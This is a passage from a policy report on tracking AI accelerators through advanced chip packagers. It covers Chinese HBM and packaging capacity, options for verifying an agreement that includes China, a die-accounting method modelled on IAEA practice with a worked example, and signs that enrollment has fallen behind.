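The memory shortage should ease by 2028. SemiAnalysis estimates, as cited by Epoch AI, that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers per month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times to 11 times over the same period, counting only Chinese supply for Huawei. Huawei is also working on a custom HBM that stacks five layers by hybrid bonding. If that reaches production, tools that governments now treat as packaging equipment would also help China make memory.

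Packaging could then become the tighter limit, because Huawei plans to get most of its performance gains from larger packages. It aims to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as powerful as the 950, but SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20%. If performance scaled in proportion to the number of transistors, the 970 would need 3.3 times as much logic silicon, or about 2,700 mm². That is more than three reticles even without HBM, and SJ's silicon interposers currently reach only about three.

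Better circuit design could reduce the area Huawei needs, and SJ's six-reticle bridge process may be ready by 2028. Even so, the view that controls can't reach Chinese packaging seems better founded for today's accelerators than for those Huawei plans to build that year. Controls on large substrates, insulating film and precision bonders might have more effect then than now.

### What this leaves outside a mandate

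Chinese accelerators make up a larger share of units than of computing power. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. A mandate that covered none of Huawei's Ascend chips would miss less than 4% of the two companies' combined computing power, and including other designers outside China would lower that share further. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

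Shares of output can be misleading if the rule is meant to detect anyone who could train a dangerous model. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be only 12% to 18% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but half to three quarters of the output it expects in 2026. A regulator that accepts the gap in coverage of Chinese packagers in 2026 should plan to review it well before 2030.

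Even if China joined, a rule that starts with HBM would not cover half of Huawei's 2026 units, because the Ascend 950PR uses slower memory. A second stage based on transistor count would cover the 950PR. By BIS's method, two 400 mm² dies at SMIC's density of 113 million transistors per mm² count as about 90 billion transistors, above a limit of 50 billion. The 950PR also scores 8,000 on the US performance measure, where the threshold is 4,800.

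### If China joined an agreement

If China took part, accelerators with Chinese dies would be subject to the same requirements as all others. The Chinese government could order SJ, JCET and any later entrant to keep records, report finished packages and admit inspectors. Only two to four plants appear to need enrolling today, so inspectors could be stationed there permanently.

Other governments would still have to trust records and hardware from a supply chain they don't control. China would have the same worry about TSMC, ASE and Amkor. How serious this is depends on what the mandate requires packagers to do.

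Counting and recording are the easiest to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors at a packaging plant could open randomly chosen accelerators, count the dies and watch what leaves the building. This would not reveal an undeclared line elsewhere, so inspectors would also need access to the companies that supply dies and HBM.

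Security parts are much harder to trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for verification features built into chips. If SJ installed a security die, the US could not be sure that the die had no hidden weakness, and China could say the same about one installed by Amkor. The proposed answers differ a good deal in how soon they could help:

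- Inspectors could scan sampled chips and compare the layout with an agreed design. Baker and colleagues treat this comparison as an unsolved research problem, and even a perfect scan would only vouch for the samples.
- Both sides could vet a separate device that sits outside the package and monitors data passing between chips. Some versions could be added to existing accelerators. This avoids relying on the packager, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.
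- Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a government could punish anyone who talks.

The practical way to start a joint mandate for packagers is with attestation and registry entries, backed by resident inspectors and interviews. A hidden packaging line needs engineers, operators and drivers, so interviews have a fair chance of finding evidence of one. Any device that restricts how a chip is used should go outside the package, where both sides can examine it.

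Inspections would have to be mutual, but most enrolled capacity is in Taiwan, and the Taiwanese government is unlikely to let officials from Beijing inspect TSMC's plants. An international body with inspectors from countries acceptable to both sides might avoid this political problem. It would also have to protect commercial secrets, since inspectors on a packaging line would learn about customers' volumes, yields and unreleased products.

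China would want something in return, and access to HBM is the obvious candidate. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how companies use exported chips could let the US replace some sweeping bans. The US could make the same trade for HBM, but it would give up the control that most limits Chinese output. In an Epoch AI scenario, Huawei gets ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, and its output rises from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Legal imports on that scale would have the same effect.

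An agreement would at least put those accelerators on record. If China later withdrew, it would keep them, and the records would stop. HBM suppliers could reduce this risk by shipping in small batches and sending each one only after the packager had accounted for the previous one.

### Unilateral, allied and joint mandates

| Kind of mandate | Packagers it could enroll | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
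| US alone | Amkor and Intel directly, others through US technology | Chinese dies, plus inspections and tool sales that depend on other governments |
| US with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | All six CoWoS-class companies outside China | Chinese dies packaged in China |
| Joint with China | All eight CoWoS-class companies | Undeclared lines, false records and untrusted security parts |

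Acting alone, the US could put conditions on most foreign dies, but it would need permission to inspect the plants in Taiwan and South Korea that finish most of the world's accelerators. It would also depend on South Korea to keep HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung out of China. An allied mandate would solve both problems, but it would still not cover Chinese dies.

Under a mandate that excludes China, a regulator has no records for Chinese dies, but it knows this and can estimate how many accelerators are involved. If China joined, the regulator would have records for nearly every accelerator but would have to judge how far to trust them. China could also run a matching mandate of its own without admitting foreign inspectors. The figures would be useful, but nobody outside China could rely on them in a dispute.

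An allied mandate is the most realistic option for the next few years, while HBM supply still limits Chinese output. Its drafters could make a later agreement with China easier by using record formats and inspection rules that a Chinese packager could adopt unchanged, and by keeping the duties separate from the export controls that China opposes.

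## How to check that enrollment covers production

A regulator can check coverage by comparing the number of logic dies that foundries report shipping with the number that enrolled packagers report putting into accelerators. Any missing dies that scrap and stock don't explain may have gone to a packager outside the mandate. This check works only for foundries that report, so the regulator has to estimate SMIC's output from less direct evidence.

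Nuclear inspectors use a similar method. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear plants, compares the stock in a plant's books with the stock on site. For dies, the calculation would be:

unexplained dies = opening stock + dies shipped to packagers − dies in finished packages − scrapped dies − closing stock

Stock includes dies in transit and in half-finished packages. When plants handle material in bulk, such as uranium powder, the IAEA expects measurement errors of 0.2% to 1%. For countable items such as dies, the accounts should balance exactly, and inspectors should investigate any gap.

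### Running the account

1. The foundry reports the wafers it ships of each covered design, with the wafer numbers, the good dies on each and the recipient.
2. The packager reports what arrived. If the two counts differ, either dies went missing on the way or one of the records is wrong.
3. The packager reports its finished packages, the dies in each, its scrap and its stock.
4. The regulator calculates the remainder separately for each design and packager, so that a surplus in one place can't cancel a shortage in another.
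5. Investigators trace the remainder.

If an OSAT tests the wafers, the foundry doesn't know how many dies are good. The account should then start from all the dies on each wafer and count failed ones as scrap. This is safer whoever does the testing, because designers can sometimes use a partly defective die in a cheaper product.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers shipped and good dies | Foundry, or the OSAT that tests the wafers | The foundry's yield |
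| Dies received and in stock | Firm that does CoW | Customers' production plans |
| Dies and HBM stacks in each package | Firm that does CoW | The makeup of unreleased products |
| Scrap | Firms that do CoW, WoS and final test | The packager's yield |
| Finished accelerators | Last packager or tester | The designer's likely sales |
| Which design each die belongs to | Chip designer and foundry | Unreleased products |

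The designer could do much of this matching itself. Under a draft tracking standard from SEMI, foundries send their reports directly to the designer, because the outsourced packager may not know what the dies do and the designer may want to keep that private. The designer's figures would be a useful third check, but the regulator should still get counts directly from the foundry and the packager.

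### How packagers track dies today

Packagers can already track a die through a factory. SEMI's E142 standard sets out how to map the position of each die and pass the maps between plants. A 2020 revision added raw materials and process conditions to the record (Sun, *Standard for Substrate Mapping Recently Updated*).

UTAC's *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023) describes how this OSAT traces individual dies in car chips. UTAC engraves a code on the base that will hold the dies. As a machine attaches each die, the system records its original position on the wafer and its new position on the base. The finished package gets its own barcode.

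Tracking between companies is less developed. Amkor's *Adding Value with Unit Level Traceability ULT in Automotive Packaging* (2020) says an industry task force has identified a need to trace dies and packaging materials through the supply chain. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* says SEMI began work on a chain-of-custody standard but then decided to build industry consensus first.

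Published error rates are scarce. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Issues Mount In Chip Manufacturing* quotes a director at Synopsys, which sells software for managing this data. He said large customers need about two months to clean up their data, after which "half a percent or so" still needs checking by hand, typically because of wrong lot numbers, incomplete files or missing test results. Another software executive said problems in the records tend to arise when material passes between companies, and a regulator would have to match records at those same handoffs.

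### A worked example

Suppose a foundry ships 1,000,000 good dies in a year, and stocks end the year unchanged. Packagers report 480,000 packages with two dies each and 25,000 scrapped dies.

| Entry | Dies |
|---|---|
| Shipped by the foundry | 1,000,000 |
| In finished packages (480,000 × 2) | 960,000 |
| Scrapped | 25,000 |
| Unexplained | 15,000 |

The unexplained dies are 1.5% of the total, enough for 7,500 accelerators. If the half-percent error rate applied to dies, it would explain about 5,000 of them. The gap is therefore too large to ignore, but it doesn't prove that anyone diverted dies.

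A small error in the foundry's yield estimate could create the whole gap. Suppose the foundry shipped 20,000 wafers with 80 dies each and used an average yield of 62.5% to estimate that 1,000,000 dies were good. If the true yield was 61.5%, it shipped 984,000 good dies, and the gap becomes a surplus of 1,000. If the true yield was 63.5%, it shipped 1,016,000, and 31,000 are missing. The regulator should therefore require counts from each wafer's test record and refuse estimates based on average yield.

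A packager could hide the same 15,000 dies by reporting 40,000 as scrap instead of 25,000, which would raise its scrap rate from 2.5% to 4%. That rate would look high at TSMC, where yields are above 98%, but low for Intel's EMIB-T, which has a yield of about 90% according to The Tribune's *TSMC unveils advanced packaging breakthroughs and 2nm roadmap at symposium*. No single scrap limit would suit both companies, because if a failed package loses both its dies, a million dies would produce about 20,000 scrapped dies at a 98% yield and 100,000 at 90%.

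Timing or product mix could also explain the gap. The foundry ships about 2,700 dies a day, so packagers may not yet have logged just under six days of shipments. Alternatively, 7,500 of the reported packages might contain four dies instead of two. Errors in the number of dies per package will matter more as packages grow. TSMC (2026) plans to produce packages with about ten large compute dies in 2028, and 15,000 dies would fill only 1,500 of them.

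Tracking HBM separately would help settle such questions. If each package has eight stacks, 7,500 hidden accelerators would need 60,000 stacks. A packager that falsely reported dies as scrap would also have to falsely report the memory as scrap or buy it from a supplier that doesn't report.

### Investigating the remainder

Investigators should first sort the missing dies by production lot. At 50 good dies per wafer, 15,000 dies come from 300 wafers, or 12 standard lots of 25 wafers. If whole lots are missing, someone has probably lost a file or sent a shipment elsewhere, and delivery records should show which. If a few dies are missing from each of many wafers, investigators should look more closely at the packager's scrap. The TSMC dies that reached Huawei would have appeared as whole missing shipments, since no enrolled packager would have reported them.

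A high scrap rate can be genuine. Semiconductor Engineering's *Debug And Traceability Of MCMs And Chiplets In The Manufacturing Test Process* describes a four-die product with an 84% yield at final test. The main fault caused 73 packages from a single wafer to fail, although all 292 dies inside them had passed earlier tests. The company could scrap these packages or sell them as a slower product. A regulator should count dies inside failed packages as scrap, but a package sold as a slower product is still a finished accelerator.

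Packagers should keep their scrap until inspectors have sampled it. If 15,000 of 40,000 supposedly scrapped dies don't exist, a random sample of ten has a 99% chance of including at least one of the missing dies. The scrap should be destroyed after the check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that governments buy broken AI chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility.

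Some small remainders will stay unexplained, and the regulator should add them up across periods, as the IAEA does. Honest mistakes should partly cancel out over time. A packager that diverted 0.4% of its dies every quarter would stay below the half-percent error rate each time, but its cumulative remainder would keep growing.

### Confidentiality and cost

Companies will object most to disclosing yields. SEMI says unwillingness to share device information has held back tracking from factory to final system in the past. A regulator could limit the disclosure by collecting totals for each design and packager, and asking for wafer-level records only when the totals disagree. It shouldn't share one company's figures with another.

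*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) describes a system in which manufacturers register each die under a unique identity and log every transfer on a shared ledger that only approved companies can use. This would make it hard to alter an old entry without being noticed, but a packager could still enter a working die as scrap, so inspectors would still have to examine the scrap.

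The cost depends on how much the checks interfere with production. Siemens' *Single device tracking* (2026) says tracking individual devices typically slows a line down, though Siemens sells software meant to prevent this. Firms that do CoW already keep die records, so most of their extra cost should come from formatting and checking those records.

Secure production areas cost much more. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, the chipmaker Infineon studied using isolated rooms at a subcontractor for final programming and testing, and found that this would turn a $2 chip into a $5 one. The increase came partly from minimum orders and higher rates for the machines. An extra $3 would be negligible on an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but reserving scarce packaging lines in the same way could delay many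 accelerators.

Random audits are more efficient. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they would probably be enough to catch diversion, because training a frontier model takes so many chips. It also proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, which would give each company a reason to check what it receives. But auditors can only sample parts that appear in a record or that they find on site, so they would miss an accelerator that a packager never recorded and has already shipped.

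### Dies from foundries that don't report

If SMIC doesn't report its shipments, the account has no starting figure. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes between hiding chip production by under-reporting the output of known machines and hiding it by running undeclared ones. Packagers could do either. Inspectors can catch under-reporting by watching a known plant, but they usually have to trace purchases from suppliers to find undeclared machines.

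| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Teardown of a finished accelerator | The dies, the memory, the packaging process and often the foundry | How many exist, and usually which plant packaged it |
| Equipment purchases | New lines and a rough upper limit on output | What the lines make and how busy they are |
| Substrate purchases | A rough upper limit on the number of large packages | How many the buyer is stockpiling |
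| Company filings | Revenue, new plants, reliance on one customer | Units made, and often the customer's name |
| Plant inspections | Machines, stock and output at that site | Lines at undeclared sites |

Teardowns are most useful when investigators can compare them with records. *Die Level Traceability as an Essential Tool in Failure Analysis* (2022) notes that die-level tracking lets investigators trace a unit back to its place on the wafer. If a die that a packager had reported as scrap turned up in a working accelerator, the report would be false. A teardown of an accelerator with SMIC dies would still identify the design, but outsiders could not trace the dies to a shipment without SMIC's records.

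Purchases are better evidence of volume. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register of critical tools and components to expose production outside approved channels. Scher and Thiergart doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Large substrates are more promising, because their makers tailor them to a particular package and so know roughly how many the customer wants. They are also in short supply, which makes it harder to build a large stockpile unnoticed.

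These limits are most useful together, because output can't exceed the lowest of them. For Huawei's HBM accelerators in 2026, the lowest is probably the memory supply.

Public data on finished chips is too coarse to catch a gap like the one in the example. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, so an owner could hide 7,500 accelerators by splitting them among a few ordinary buildings.

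### From the account to a coverage figure

The regulator can now estimate coverage by dividing the number of accelerators that enrolled packagers report by the total number, including the unexplained ones and those made with dies from foundries that don't report. Suppose the indirect evidence suggests that unenrolled packagers finished 20,000 to 40,000 accelerators with such dies. If they finished 40,000 and all 7,500 unexplained accelerators exist, coverage would be 480,000 ÷ 527,500, or 91%. If they finished 20,000 and none of the unexplained accelerators exist, it would be 480,000 ÷ 500,000, or 96%.

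Explaining every missing die would narrow this range by less than 1.5 percentage points, while an exact figure for the other foundries would narrow it by more than 3.5. Once the die account has few gaps left, the regulator would do better to assign its next inspector to substrate and HBM sales than to the last few thousand missing dies.

### Signs that enrollment has fallen behind

A yearly estimate comes too late to catch a new packager quickly. Some signs should prompt questions right away:

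- a company that isn't enrolled orders precision bonders, buys interposer wafers or starts a CoW line;
- an HBM maker or a maker of large substrates gets a new customer that isn't on the list;
- a designer sells more accelerators while its enrolled packagers report no increase;
- an enrolled packager passes work to a subcontractor;
- a packager's scrap rate rises without a new product to explain it, or its unexplained dies keep growing;
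- a teardown finds a die that no enrolled packager reported using.

The regulator should also check any product that changes packagers. In September 2026, DIGITIMES (2026) reported that Google was considering TSMC's CoWoS as a backup for a TPU it had planned to package with Intel's EMIB-T, because substrate yields were lagging. TSMC and Intel would both be enrolled, but a designer in the same position could turn to a smaller packager that might not be, and the regulator would want to know before the first dies arrived there.

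None of these signs proves that a company is finishing accelerators. An OSAT may buy bonders for server CPUs, and a new HBM customer may only be running tests. The regulator should ask the company what the line is for and visit if the answer doesn't fit its purchases. If the company is joining logic to HBM, the regulator should enroll it, and reporting foundries should withhold further covered dies until the company is enrolled.
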